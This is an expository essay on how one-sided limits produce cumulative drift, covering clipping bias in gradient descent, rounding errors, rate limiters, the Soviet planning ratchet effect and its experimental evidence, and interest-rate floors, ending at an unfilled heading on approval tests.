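# One-sided limits and cumulative drift in systems that optimize

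## How a limit that cuts more on one side moves an average

A one-sided limit removes more in one direction than in the other. Many ordinary limits can work this way. A government may cap how fast a price can rise, an engineer may bound how quickly a motor speeds up, and a company that trains a language model may bound how much one batch of data can change it. People set such limits to keep a system stable or safe, and they mostly judge a limit by what it does on a single occasion. Over many occasions, though, ups and downs that would have cancelled no longer fully cancel. The remainders add up, and the system can end up in a state nobody intended.

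Machine-learning researchers call this effect clipping bias, and electronics engineers call it offset shift. Economists have studied a related effect since the 1950s in factories whose planning targets rise after a good year. The arithmetic is much the same in all these fields and, apart from one integral, is no harder than averaging four numbers.

### A random walk with a cap

Suppose a quantity changes at each step by −2, −1, +1 or +2, all equally likely. The average change is zero, and after 100 steps the quantity is as likely to be above its starting point as below it. If a rule limits each rise to +1, the four equally likely changes become −2, −1, +1 and +1, and their average is −0.25. After 100 steps, the quantity will on average be 25 below its starting point.

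The rule changes the outcome on only one step in four, and each time it removes one unit, so the average bias is 0.25 units per step. This would be hard to notice over a few steps, because the random scatter of one step is about 1.3, five times the bias. But the bias grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the scatter grows only with its square root, since random steps partly cancel each other. The two are equal after 27 steps. After 100 steps the expected displacement is 25 against a scatter of 13, and after 10,000 steps it is 2,500 against 130. Drift is this accumulation of movement in one direction.

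The Vancouver Stock Exchange started a share index at 1,000 in January 1982. After each change, its computer calculated the index to four decimal places and then dropped the last digit instead of rounding, which could lower the index but never raise it. The dropped digit could be anything from 0 to 9, so the average loss was 0.00045 points. Floyd (1985), a computer scientist, wrote in an unpublished note based on a newspaper report that after 22 months the index was 574.081 points below its correct value of 1098.892. At the average loss, that shortfall would take nearly 1.3 million updates, or about 2,800 per trading day, which is consistent with the newspaper's statement that there were often as many as 3,000.

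### The clipping identity

To clip a value is to replace anything beyond a bound by the bound itself. Let X be a change before clipping, let L be the lower bound and U the upper one, and write (z)₊ for z when z is positive and for zero otherwise. Clipping adds (L − X)₊ to values that are too low and subtracts (X − U)₊ from values that are too high. It leaves everything else alone. Taking averages (E stands for the average over all steps) gives

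$$E[\text{clip}(X)] - E[X] = E[(L-X)_+] - E[(X-U)_+].$$

Clipping changes the mean by the average amount cut from below minus the average amount cut from above. These averages include the steps where the limit cuts nothing, so they depend on both how often it cuts and how much. In the capped walk, nothing is cut from below and one unit is cut from above on a quarter of the steps, which again gives a change of −0.25.

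Values between the bounds do not appear on the right-hand side of the equation, so two systems can behave identically on 95 of 100 steps and still drift in opposite directions because of the other five.

The identity also limits how large the bias can be, because the difference between two cuts can never be larger than their sum. *Exact Minimax One-Bit Unbiased Compression* (2026) uses this for a normal (bell-curve) variable with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean within a distance c of zero. If the bounds are at plus and minus c + t, the bias is at most 2(φ(t) − t·Q(t)), where φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t and Q(t) is the probability of a value above t under that curve. That comes to about 0.17 for t = 1, 0.017 for t = 2 and 0.0008 for t = 3. So with bell-shaped noise, where the bounds can be set a little farther out, doing so can make the bias very small.

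This reassurance depends on the noise having thin tails, and researchers have observed heavy-tailed noise in the training of language models. *Weak-$L^\alpha$ Noise, Strong Guarantees* (Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues, 2026) studies noise in which the chance of a value larger than $u$ falls only like $u^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 1 and 2. The bound on the bias then shrinks only like the clipping level to the power $-(\alpha - 1)$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, halving the bound requires raising the clipping level fourfold.

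### Drift toward the looser side

Suppose the noise is symmetric around zero, but values below −a become −a and values above b become b, where b is larger than a. Falls are then limited more tightly than rises.

The average cut from above is E[(X − b)₊]. To compute it, slice the excess into thin layers. A value x that lands above b fills every layer between b and x, so the average height of the pile is the sum, over all layers t above b, of the probability that X reaches past t. That is the integral of P(X > t) from b to infinity. By symmetry, the average cut from below is the same integral started at a. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the stretch where they differ:

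$$E[\text{clip}(X)] = \int_a^\infty P(X>t)\,dt - \int_b^\infty P(X>t)\,dt = \int_a^b P(X>t)\,dt.$$

A probability is never negative, so the integral is positive whenever the noise sometimes exceeds a, and the average moves toward the looser side. For standard normal noise with bounds at −1 and +2, the average rises by 0.075 per step. In the capped walk the looser side is below, so the average moves down. The chance of a fall larger than t is one quarter for t between 1 and 2, so the integral is 0.25 and the average falls by that amount per step.

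Loosening one side of a limit to let more through also shifts the average toward that side, even when the inputs are noise that carries no information about which direction is better.

Bounds that are symmetric around zero can also cut more on one side, if the noise is not centered midway between them. *Locally Private Subgraph Counting via Noisy Adjacency Matrix* (2025) analyzes a method for counting triangles of mutual friends in a social network without exposing who knows whom. The method adds noise to the data and clips some of the results to the range from −κ to κ. If the true value μ is positive and the noise is symmetric around it, the upper bound is some distance y above μ, while the lower bound is 2μ + y below it. Clipping therefore cuts more from the top, and the clipped average is too low by the integral of the tail probability from y to 2μ + y. If a share β of the values lies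 above the upper bound, the tail probability never exceeds β over that interval, which has length 2μ. The average is therefore too low by at most 2μβ, a relative error of at most 2β.

In tests on two real networks, the clipping bias was negligible next to the noise that the method adds for privacy, so a lopsided cut does not always matter. But the method computes an estimate and stops. A bias too small to notice in one estimate can dominate when a system takes a million steps, each starting from the result of the last.

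### Even limits on uneven inputs

A symmetric limit can still move the average when the inputs are uneven. A gambler wins 9 with probability 0.1 and loses 1 with probability 0.9. The average is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so the game is fair. Clipping every result to the range from −1 to 1 leaves the losses unchanged but shrinks the wins from 9 to 1, so the average becomes 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The average falls by 0.8 because the limit cuts 8 units from above on a tenth of the plays and nothing from below.

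Widening the range reduces the bias, but with bounds at −5 and 5 the gambler still loses 0.4 per play on average. The bias disappears only when the upper bound reaches 9, because the limit then no longer changes any payoff.

A limit that treats both directions alike can still cut more on one side, depending on what people apply it to. If the inputs are symmetric around zero, an even clip leaves their average at zero. In neural-network training, the inputs are gradients, the corrections that an algorithm computes from each batch of data. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023) note in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* that when the distribution of gradients is entirely symmetric, clipping does not change the direction of the average correction. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) reports that gradients on real datasets tend to be symmetric, and predicts that the bias will be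 small for that reason. To find out whether a limit is one-sided in a particular system, people have to take measurements on that system.

The usual rounding rule, which rounds to the nearest value and breaks ties toward the even digit, has no bias on random data, but it went wrong in one well-documented case. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) traces the cause of a failure that users had been reporting for more than two years. Training GPT-2, an early language model, with 16-bit numbers and a memory-saving procedure called flash attention went normally for several thousand steps, and then the model's error exploded.

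Qiu and Yao narrowed the fault down to a few components in the second layer of the network. The rounding errors there mostly had the same sign, and each error multiplied a pattern that was nearly the same from one word to the next and from one training step to the next. The errors would have scattered if the pattern had kept changing, or cancelled if their signs had been mixed. Their running total stayed positive throughout the hundred steps before the collapse.

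A running total that climbs before a crash could be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause. The explanation is convincing because Qiu and Yao then changed the procedure slightly so that the rounding was no longer biased in one direction, and training became stable. They also replayed the same data in the same order, which rules out a lucky batch as the reason for the improvement.

### Drift and shifted resting points

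The capped walk has no restoring force, which is something that pulls a system back harder the further it has moved. Many real systems have one, and it changes the outcome. Examples include a thermostat and a customer who complains more loudly as quality drops.

A restoring force can stop the drift in the capped walk. If the quantity also moves back by 10% of its distance from zero at each step, an average position of m becomes 0.9m − 0.25 one step later. The pull is weak at first, so the average falls almost as fast as before. The pull grows with distance, and at −2.5 it is +0.25 per step, which exactly offsets the cap. The average is about −1.6 after 10 steps and −2.2 after 20, and it has almost stopped moving after 50. The cap still lowers the average by 0.25 per step, but the restoring force makes it settle at −2.5 instead of continuing to fall.

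The size of the shift is the bias per step divided by the strength of the pull. With a pull of 1% instead of 10%, the average eventually settles at −25, but after 100 steps it is only around −16 and still falling. Over a record of that length, a weak pull is hard to distinguish from no pull, which is one reason people disagree about whether a given system is drifting.

The resting point also depends on what the limit applies to. In the calculation above, the cap applies only to the random step, and the pull is added afterwards. *Clipped or Unclipped?* (Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this arrangement from the more usual one, in which an algorithm receives the pull and the noise as a single number and clips the whole. If the cap of +1 applies to the whole move, the resting point shifts from −2.5 to near −5. At −5 the pull is +0.5, so the four possible moves are −1.5,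 −0.5, +1.5 and +2.5. The cap reduces the last two to +1, and the four then add up to zero. Half of the time the cap removes the pull along with the excess, which halves the restoring force, so the quantity has to go twice as far before the forces balance.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove a clean version of this for stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which repeatedly takes a small step against a noisy estimate of a slope. Their example is a bowl with its lowest point at zero and a slope of μx at position x. The noise is a with a small probability q and −b otherwise, with b chosen so that it averages zero. Clip the noisy slope at a level λ between b and a, and the method settles at

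$$x_\lambda = \frac{q\,(a-\lambda)}{(1-q)\,\mu}$$

instead of at the bottom. The gambler's numbers fit: with a = 9, q = 0.1, b = 1, a slope factor μ of 1 and clipping at 2, the resting point is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. It lies above zero because the method moves against the slope, and the clip weakens exactly those rare large readings that would have sent it down. The division by 0.9 is the lost pull again, since on one step in ten the clip binds and the position makes no difference. Running the method longer does not help. With suitably shrinking steps it converges to 0.78 with certainty, and so does the average of all its positions. If the noise is symmetric instead, the resting point stays at the bottom of the bowl.

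Nekrasova and colleagues prove a similar but more general result. If the clipping level is fixed and sufficiently large, the error falls until it reaches a neighbourhood whose size depends on the clipping bias. They also prove a matching lower bound for noise that does not depend on the position, so a sharper analysis could not remove that neighbourhood. Using a higher clipping level for a longer run does help.

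Clipping can still reduce the total error for a while, when the scatter it removes outweighs the bias it adds. Suvorikova and colleagues tested this on a public log of about 12 million recommendations picked by an algorithm, which they used to estimate how often people would click if the items were shown at random. Items that the algorithm rarely picked get weights of up to 12,500, so a few records produce huge corrections, which clipping limits. They chose a clipping level on separate runs, kept it fixed, and compared the clipped and unclipped methods by the error that only one run in twenty exceeds. At the run length used to choose the level, the clipped method had 0.63 times the error of the unclipped one. The ratio rose to 0.79 at about 4.2 million samples and 1.89 at 33.6 million.

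The likely explanation, which the paper also gives, is that clipping shifts the point where the method settles. More data shrinks the random error of both methods, but the distance between the clipped method's resting point and the right answer stays the same and eventually makes up most of the remaining error. A team that tested only at the first length would have correctly concluded that clipping helped there, but would have been wrong to extend that conclusion to the longer run.

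### Limits on speed

Some limits restrict how fast a quantity can change but not how large it can be. MathWorks' *Rate Limiter*, the standard building block for this in control engineering, has separate settings for the fastest permitted rise and the fastest permitted fall. When these two rates differ, the output can have a different average from the input.

Suppose a target alternates between 10 and 0, spending five steps at each, so its average is 5. A follower moves toward the target, but it can rise by at most 1 per step and fall by at most 5. Starting from 0, the follower climbs through 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 while the target is at 10. When the target drops to 0, the follower returns to 0 in one step and stays there for the other four. Its positions over the cycle add up to 15, so its average is 1.5 instead of 5.

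Every later cycle is the same, so the follower stays 3.5 too low on average for as long as the pattern lasts. The average doesn't fall further because the follower always moves toward a target that doesn't depend on where the follower has been, and the gap between the two acts as a restoring force. If the follower starts at 10 instead, it settles into the same cycle within the first ten steps.

Slower changes in the target shrink the bias, because the limit is as lopsided as before but restricts the follower much less often. If the target spends fifty steps at each level, the follower has time to reach 10 and stay there, and its average is 4.6.

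Equal limits are better, but the average can still be wrong if they are too tight. If the follower may rise or fall by up to 5 per step, its average is 5, which is correct. If it may rise or fall by only 1, starting at 0 gives the positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and an average of 2.5, while starting at 5 gives an average of 7.5. The limit now binds on every step, so the size of the gap doesn't affect how far the follower moves, and the follower never recovers from its starting position.

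*Check For Op-Amp DC Offset Shift* (Electronic Design, 1993) explains that no operational amplifier, a basic component of analogue circuits, can raise its output exactly as fast as it can lower it. When a signal changes quickly enough, the amplifier limits one direction more than the other, so the average output voltage shifts even though the input is balanced. Slow signals are unaffected, so a test with slow signals would not reveal the fault.

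### Three questions for any limit

The first step in analyzing a system with a limit is to find out which side loses more. Under the identity, this means adding up what the limit removes in each direction, across the inputs the system actually receives. The limit's settings alone are not enough to tell, as the gambler's case shows.

Even a tiny loss will matter in time if no restoring force opposes it, because the loss keeps accumulating. If there is a restoring force, its strength determines how far the system moves and how long it takes to settle. It is worth checking whether the limit weakens that force too.

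Finally, drift depends on whether the reference moves. In the follower example, the target is fixed, so the follower is measured against the same thing every cycle. In Vancouver, the exchange computed each new index value from the previous one, which had already lost its last digit. If it had computed each value from the original base, the error on any day would have been less than a thousandth of a point. The reference also moves in approval tests that compare each new version of a product with the last approved version instead of the original.

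A restoring force can fail to stop drift if its reference point moves. Take the capped walk with the 10% pull, which settles at −2.5, and suppose that every 50 steps someone resets zero to the current position. The pull then works toward the new zero, and the cap pushes the quantity another 2.5 below it before the next reset. The average falls indefinitely at 0.05 per step, a fifth of the original speed, yet in the records, the system would appear to rest close to its reference at each reset.

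### Terms from reinforcement learning

Many of the current disputes about one-sided limits concern reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Its policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its actions. For a language model, the actions are tokens, the words and pieces of words that it writes. Entropy measures how spread out the choices are. A policy that picks between two tokens with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that picks the same token of the two 99 times in 100 has about 0.08 bits. In a common training method, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. Training then makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those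 in answers with a negative advantage less likely. For example, if a model gets two of eight answers to a hard mathematics problem right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the group average is 0.25. The two right answers then have an advantage of +0.75 each and the six wrong ones −0.25 each. These advantages add up to zero, but they are lopsided in the same way as the gambler's wins and losses.

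## Planning targets that rise with good results, 1950s to today

Every factory in the Soviet Union had an output target, and its managers earned a bonus for meeting it. Planners knew much less than the managers about what a factory could produce, so they started from its previous output when setting the target. In the 1950s the American economist Joseph Berliner published studies based on interviews with emigrants who knew Soviet industry from the 1930s and 1940s. The emigrants described managers who concealed capacity, hoarded labour and materials, and rushed to finish the quota at the end of each period. If monthly output fell one percentage point short, the director lost a bonus usually worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary. Going well beyond the target earned only a little extra and raised the next target.

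Economists call this holding back of effort the ratchet effect. Last year's output is a moving reference, like the previous day's index in Vancouver, but factory managers can see the rule and respond to it.

American factories had the same problem without a central planner. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010) quote a worker at a tire plant that paid by the piece, taken from a 1931 study by the industrial sociologist Stanley Mathewson. When people in one department raised their earnings to $12 a day, the company cut the rate. They concluded that the company would pay at most $7 a day for that work, and they took care not to produce more than that.

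### What an extra unit is worth

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, treats the enterprise's problem as a choice over many periods, in which a better result brings a reward now and a more ambitious target later. A simple rule is enough to calculate the trade-off. Let $q_t$ be this year's target and $y_t$ this year's output, and let the planners set

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + k + \lambda\,(y_t - q_t).$$

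The constant k is the growth planners demand every year regardless of results, and λ is the share of any surplus or shortfall they build into the next target. The enterprise earns a bonus of b for each unit above the target and loses b for each unit below it.

One extra unit this year earns b. It also raises next year's target by λ. If later output stays the same, the target for the year after is higher by λ(1 − λ), because the planners have meanwhile corrected part of the increase. With λ = 0.3 the successive increases are 0.3, 0.21, 0.147 and so on, and they add up to exactly one unit. Without interest, the enterprise would eventually pay back the whole bonus. At an interest rate of r, later losses weigh less, and the extra unit is worth

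$$b - b\sum_{s=1}^{\infty}\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)^{s-1}}{(1+r)^s} = b\,\frac{r}{r+\lambda}.$$

For r = 0.1 and λ = 0.3, the planners in effect pay a quarter of the advertised bonus b.

A lasting improvement loses value in the same proportion. If the enterprise finds a way to make one extra unit every year, the improvement would be worth 11b in today's money under a fixed target. Under the rule, the surplus over the target shrinks from 1 to 0.7 to 0.49 and so on, so the improvement is worth only 2.75b.

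The loss depends on how long the manager expects to stay. A manager who will leave after next year bears only the first increase in the target, which costs 0.3b one year from now, and so keeps about 73 percent of the bonus. The successor bears the rest of the loss.

How much output the economy loses depends on how hard it is to produce more. If the effort needed for each further unit rises in direct proportion to the number of extra units, a bonus that would have brought 20 extra units brings only 5. Output is 15 units lower every year, but the gap doesn't widen, so this is a shifted resting point rather than drift.

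The same λ that discourages effort also lets planners use output to correct unrealistic targets. If output stays constant and the planners demand growth of k = 3 a year, the target settles 10 units above output, where the downward correction of 0.3 × 10 cancels the yearly increase of 3. If the planners ignored results, λ would be zero and the enterprise would keep its full bonus for every extra unit, but the target would rise by 3 every year whatever the factory could produce.

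### A reform that rewarded ambitious targets

Before the year began, managers also had a reason to understate what they could produce, since a low target is easier to meet. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) analyzes a reform that began in 1971 and addressed this problem. The planners first set a tentative target and bonus fund. The enterprise could then choose a different target, and its planned bonus rose by β for each unit it added. At the end of the year, it received α for each unit above its chosen target and lost γ for each unit below, where α < β < γ.

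An enterprise that knows exactly what it will produce earns the most by promising that amount. Each unit it promises and delivers earns β, each unit beyond the promise earns only α, and each promised unit it fails to deliver incurs a penalty larger than β.

Under uncertainty, raising the chosen target by one unit earns β for sure. It then costs α if output turns out above the target and γ if output turns out below. The enterprise stops raising the target when the expected cost equals β, which happens when the probability of meeting the target is

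$$P = \frac{\gamma-\beta}{\gamma-\alpha}.$$

The Soviet instructions required α to be at least 30 percent below β and γ at least 30 percent above it. With values of 0.7, 1 and 1.3, P is one half, so the enterprise picks a target it expects to meet half the time. If the planners raise the penalty γ to 2, P rises to 0.77 and the enterprise picks a lower, safer target. Planners can therefore use uneven penalties to move the reported figure away from the middle of what the enterprise expects. Weitzman suggests a high γ for raw materials and other basic goods, because a shortage there spreads through the economy.

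The reform reduced the ratchet effect by delaying it. In principle, the planners fixed all the numbers at the start of a five-year plan and left them alone until the next. If the same series of target increases starts four years later than in the example above, the present value of its cost falls from 0.75b to about 0.51b, and the enterprise keeps almost half of its bonus instead of a quarter. The delay has this effect only if managers believe the planners will wait. Weitzman notes that the instructions allowed new targets in extraordinary situations, and that the authorities had tinkered with earlier schemes to even out bonuses between enterprises.

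### Did Soviet planners follow the rule?

Most economists assumed that Soviet planners raised targets after good results, a practice called the ratchet, but in 1980 David Granick argued from statistics that they did not. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* (1982) defends the accepted view. It uses East German data to show that the authorities adjusted targets after the fact, partly in response to performance, and argues that Granick's Soviet sources are evidence for the ratchet. Adjusting targets after the fact makes the question hard to settle from published figures, because if a ministry lowers the target of an enterprise that has fallen behind, the final record shows only that the enterprise met the lower target.

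Even where targets follow results, managers may not always hold back. Bain, Miller and colleagues (1987), in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, study a manager who gets a fixed sum for reaching the target plus a reward for exceeding it. They show that this manager produces below capacity only under certain conditions, and that planners can use the ratchet to find out how fast average capacity is growing. The fixed sum can make the last few units before the target worth far more than b, which gives the manager a strong reason to produce them, whatever happens to the next target.

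Roland and Szafarz (1990) object to how these models treat the planner. If a target is seen as the planner's forecast of capacity, the rule with λ describes a planner who corrects each forecast by a fixed share of the last error. Roland and Szafarz call this assumption rather crude and argue for modeling planners as using the information available to them. Such a planner would know that managers hold back, and would not assume that a modest result showed their full capacity.

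Because the plan set most targets in rubles, managers could also meet a rising target by raising prices instead of producing more. *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (Harrison and Kim, 2006) describes how enterprises did this covertly by modifying products and claiming that the quality had improved. Official statistics show Soviet machinery output growing by 11.2 percent a year between 1951 and 1987. The CIA's estimate, which tries to remove hidden inflation, is 5.6 percent. Over 36 years, the official rate implies a 46-fold increase and the CIA's rate a sevenfold one. For fuels the two rates are almost the same, 5.6 and 5.5 percent, probably because coal is much harder to present as a new product. The CIA figures are estimates too, but a general error in its method would not easily explain why the gap is so much larger for machinery than for fuels.

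This kind of error accumulates. Each year's inflated output became part of the record, and the planners based the prices of new products on the costs producers reported.

Harrison and Kim also give a reason to doubt that easier targets would have solved the problem. In the mid-1970s Soviet planners reduced the pressure, partly because they believed managers would then use resources more efficiently, but growth slowed. Harrison and Kim argue that under demanding plans, managers had used much of the money from corrupt deals to help their enterprises meet the plan, and that under easier plans they kept more of it for themselves. Their argument fits the timing, but nobody can measure the pressure of a plan directly, so the evidence that it eased comes mainly from what officials said they believed and intended.

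### Targets that rise more easily than they fall

The rule with λ moves targets equally in both directions. An enterprise that beats its target by 10 gets a target 3 units higher, and one that misses by 10 gets a target 3 units lower. The word "ratchet" suggests that targets only rise, since a mechanical ratchet turns only one way. In lecture slides on Soviet planning that draw on Berliner, Grigoriadis gives the rule as "Always up, never down". Whether targets in a given organization only rise is an empirical question, and the answer greatly affects the outcome.

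Suppose a factory produces 90 or 110 units a year with equal probability, and k is zero. Under the two-way rule, the target averages 100, the same as output. If the planners instead add 30 percent of every surplus to the target but subtract only 10 percent of every shortfall, the target settles around 105, where the increase after a good year (0.3 × 5) equals the decrease after a bad one (0.1 × 15). The factory beats this target by 5 in good years and misses it by 15 in bad ones, so it falls short by 5 on average, although it is as productive as before. If the planners never lower the target, it climbs toward 110, the factory's highest output.

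In this example the target stops rising at 110 because output never goes higher. If output in a lucky year has no firm upper limit, an upward-only rule makes the target drift, because each new record raises it and nothing lowers it.

One-way updating also greatly strengthens the incentive to hold back. Suppose an unusually good year lifts the target above anything the enterprise will produce again. The last unit produced that year earns the manager a bonus of b but permanently raises the target by 0.3 units. At 10 percent interest, losing 0.3b every year costs 3b in today's money. The extra unit therefore leaves the manager 2b worse off, whereas under the two-way rule the manager kept a quarter of the bonus for it.

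A manager can also leave output alone and change the accounts. Leone and Rock (2002) study this in *Empirical tests of budget ratcheting and its effect on managers' discretionary accrual choices*. Accruals are the accounting judgments that decide in which year a cost or a sale counts. In the example, a manager who shifts 10 units of profit from each good year to the next bad one reports 100 every year, so the target stays at 100 instead of rising to 105. The owners see a steady business and don't learn how much it can earn in a good year.

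Some people have reasons to report too much. *Bureaucrats, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation*, which uses data from Chinese cities, finds that officials increasingly exaggerate economic performance during a top official's first term, peaking in the last year. A higher future target matters least then to someone who is about to move, as in the calculation for a departing manager. But promotion is also closest then, and the study attributes the exaggeration to competition with political rivals. The timing alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

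### Planners who cannot promise

The planners described so far follow a rule that everyone knows in advance, but real planners can change the rule once they have learned something. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models this with a planner who deals with a firm over two periods and doesn't know whether its productivity is high or low. The planner offers a fixed payment plus a bonus per unit, sees the output, and can then offer different terms for the second period.

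Money paid to the firm has a social cost in this model, so the planner wants to leave the firm as little profit as possible. But the terms must let a weak firm break even, and a productive firm makes a profit under those terms. Freixas and colleagues prove that this profit grows as the planner becomes more convinced that the firm is weak. A productive firm therefore gains from looking weak in the first period.

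In Charness and colleagues' laboratory version, a worker keeps everything he or she produces and pays the firm a fee. The cost of effort for an output of e is 0.005e² for an able worker and 0.01e² for a less able one, so the best output is 100 for the able worker and 50 for the less able one. After subtracting the cost of effort, the able worker has 50 left and the less able worker has 25, which are also the highest fees the firm could charge them.

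Suppose the firm starts with a fee of 25, which both kinds of worker can accept. An able worker who produces 100 earns 25 in the first stage. The firm then knows the worker is able and raises the fee to 50, which leaves the worker nothing in the second stage. An able worker who produces only 50 in the first stage has 37.5 net of effort and earns 12.5 after the fee. The firm learns nothing and keeps the fee at 25, so the worker can produce 100 in the second stage and earn another 25, for a total of 37.5. The worker gains 12.5 by hiding their ability, but the two sides together lose 12.5 of output net of effort.

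A promise not to raise the fee would solve the problem if the worker could rely on it. But once the firm knows that a worker is able, it gains 25 by breaking the promise. Hiding ability costs the worker 12.5 in each period of the first stage and gains them 25 in each period of the second, so the worker loses money by hiding it if the first stage is more than twice as long as the second.

A planner can instead pay the firm to reveal what it can do. Freixas and colleagues find that the planner may have to offer first-period terms that would be wasteful if there were only one period, and that the bonus per unit should generally be higher than in the one-period case. The ratchet effect can therefore cause waste even when the firm reveals what it can do.

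Hiding ability matters more when there are more than two levels of it. Laffont and Tirole (1988) allow a continuous range and put much more emphasis on pooling, in which firms of different ability produce the same amount, so their output doesn't distinguish them. They also explain why the missing promise is a common problem outside planned economies. Contracts are expensive to write and nobody can foresee every contingency, so organizations give some people discretion, which those people can use to exploit what others have revealed.

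### Experiments on holding back

The ratchet effect is hard to measure in a workplace because nobody knows how much the workers could have produced. Researchers avoid this problem in laboratory experiments by fixing each participant's ability or measuring it separately.

The first results were mixed. In Chaudhuri's 1998 experiment, most participants playing the agent revealed their type in the first period, and those playing the principal often failed to take advantage of it. People have little reason to restrict output if high output rarely leads to tougher terms. For *Gaming against Managers in Incentive Systems* (1999), Cooper and colleagues ran a planning game with Chinese students and with Chinese managers who knew the situation from their own work. Both groups moved toward hiding high productivity, but only gradually and never completely. Much like the workers in the tire plant, people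 apparently have to experience the consequences of good results before they start to avoid them.

Charness and colleagues simplified the game so that the worker chose between high and low output and the firm chose between high and low pay. Workers held back output substantially when pairs were fixed. The effect nearly disappeared when participants could choose between their current partner and an alternative at each stage, whether firms outnumbered workers or workers outnumbered firms.

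A surplus of firms helps because an able worker who faces a fee of 50 can leave for a firm that charges 25. Working honestly then earns 25 twice, which beats the 37.5 from hiding. A surplus of workers can also help, even though it seems to make things worse for them, because it makes it less certain that a worker will stay with the same firm. Hiding costs 12.5 now and gains 25 later only if the worker is still at that firm, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of staying is above one half.

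Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, had participants at Texas Tech University do real work instead of choosing an effort level from a list. They paid one group a fixed rate per piece for two work periods to measure what people produced when they had no reason to hold back. For another group, the rate fell in the second period if a worker had produced too much in the first. This group produced significantly less in the first period than the fixed-rate group.

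When the pay cut depended on the output of a whole group, people hardly held back at all. If ten people share a target, one person's extra unit raises it by only a tenth as much, so with the earlier numbers that person keeps 92.5 percent of the bonus instead of 25. The other nine bear most of the cost. But everyone has the same incentive, so they all work at full speed and bring on the pay cut that each of them would like to avoid. When Cardella and Depew let the group talk before starting, people coordinated on holding back again.

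They also found that workers who restricted their output were less productive afterwards, probably because they had practised less. The loss could therefore grow each year instead of staying fixed, since someone who keeps holding back also misses practice that would have improved later years. An experiment with two periods can't show whether the gap keeps widening or levels off as the other workers run out of things to learn.

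Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about communication in *Turning the Ratchet*. In their mathematical model, an employer deals with many workers, and the able ones reveal their ability a few at a time. If the employer breaks a promise to one of them, the others hear about it and stop revealing anything. The employer keeps its promises as long as the information still to come is worth more than the cost of keeping them. Workers receive most of the reward for revealing their ability in the first periods, so the employer has less to gain by breaking its word.

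The two results are compatible. In the experiment, high output led to a pay cut under the conditions set for the task, and workers could use communication only to agree on avoiding the cut. In the model, the employer decides whether to cut pay and has something to lose by doing so. Whether communication helps or hurts therefore depends on whether the workers can punish whoever sets the target.

### Evidence from workplaces

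There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Cardella and Depew summarize three studies. In a field experiment by Bellemare and Shearer, workers at a tree-planting firm planted less during a trial period when low output could raise their piece rate afterwards. Macartney found declines in student performance consistent with teachers reducing their effort where bonuses depended on beating targets. Allen and Lueck found little sign of the effect in contracts between landowners and tenant farmers. The tree-planting result is the most direct evidence because the experimenters varied the incentive themselves and compared the trial with a control period.

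The most serious challenge to the ratchet effect comes from research on senior managers. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) use nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. Like earlier researchers, they find strong evidence that companies raise targets after good performance. But they also asked how difficult the targets were, and managers rated their next target as easier after a good year. Matejka and colleagues therefore reject the ratchet effect for this group.

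A target can rise and still become easier to meet if performance has improved by more. Suppose a manager beats a target of 100 by 10 and knows that 6 of those 10 units will last. If the company raises the target to 104, the manager now expects to beat it by 2. Someone who looked only at the targets would see a ratchet, although the good result has left the manager better off. Matejka and colleagues use a model to show that earlier tests can make this mistake and find a ratchet effect where there is none.

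Their result was stronger where successful managers had more private information about future performance and where long-term commitments were more credible. The role of commitment fits the theory well, since the ratchet effect in Freixas and colleagues' model comes from a lack of commitment. However, the measure of difficulty relies on the managers' own judgment, and someone who has just had a good year may simply feel more confident. The finding also applies to senior managers, who can negotiate, so it provides little evidence about workers whose piece rate a company can cut overnight.

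### A floor under interest rates

The ratchet effect requires people who look ahead, but a one-sided limit on interest rates can hold down average inflation without anyone concealing anything. Many central banks aim for 2 percent inflation, so they raise interest rates when inflation is too high and cut them when it is too low. They can't cut rates far below zero, because people can hold cash instead, which pays no interest but keeps its face value.

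As a stylized example, suppose a central bank targets 2 percent inflation, its normal interest rate is 2 percent, and it cannot cut the rate below zero. Each year, a shock would change inflation by −3, 0 or +3 percentage points with equal probability if the bank did nothing, and each one-point change in the interest rate offsets one point of the shock. The bank can fully offset a shock of +3, so inflation stays at 2 percent. It can cut by only 2 points in response to a shock of −3, so inflation falls to 1 percent. Average inflation is therefore about 1.67 percent, a third of a point below the target.

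The shortfall grows if people come to expect it. Lenders who expect less inflation accept lower interest rates, so the normal rate also falls by a third of a point, and the bank has that much less room to cut in the next bad year. This lowers average inflation by another ninth of a point, then by a twenty-seventh, and so on until it settles at 1.5 percent. It settles because the floor binds in only one year out of three, and in the other two the bank restores inflation to 2 percent. If the floor were binding every year, each fall in expected inflation would cause an equal fall in actual inflation, and inflation would never settle.

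The central bank can remove the bias by responding less strongly to high inflation than to low inflation. In the example, it would raise interest rates by only 2 points after a shock of +3 and let inflation reach 3 percent in those years. The three outcomes are then 3, 2 and 1 percent, so average inflation returns to 2 percent and the normal interest rate recovers too. The drawback is that inflation misses the target in two years out of three instead of one, and a critic who looked only at the years of high inflation would conclude that the bank was too lenient.

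## Approval tests that let quality slip, from drug trials to AI releases

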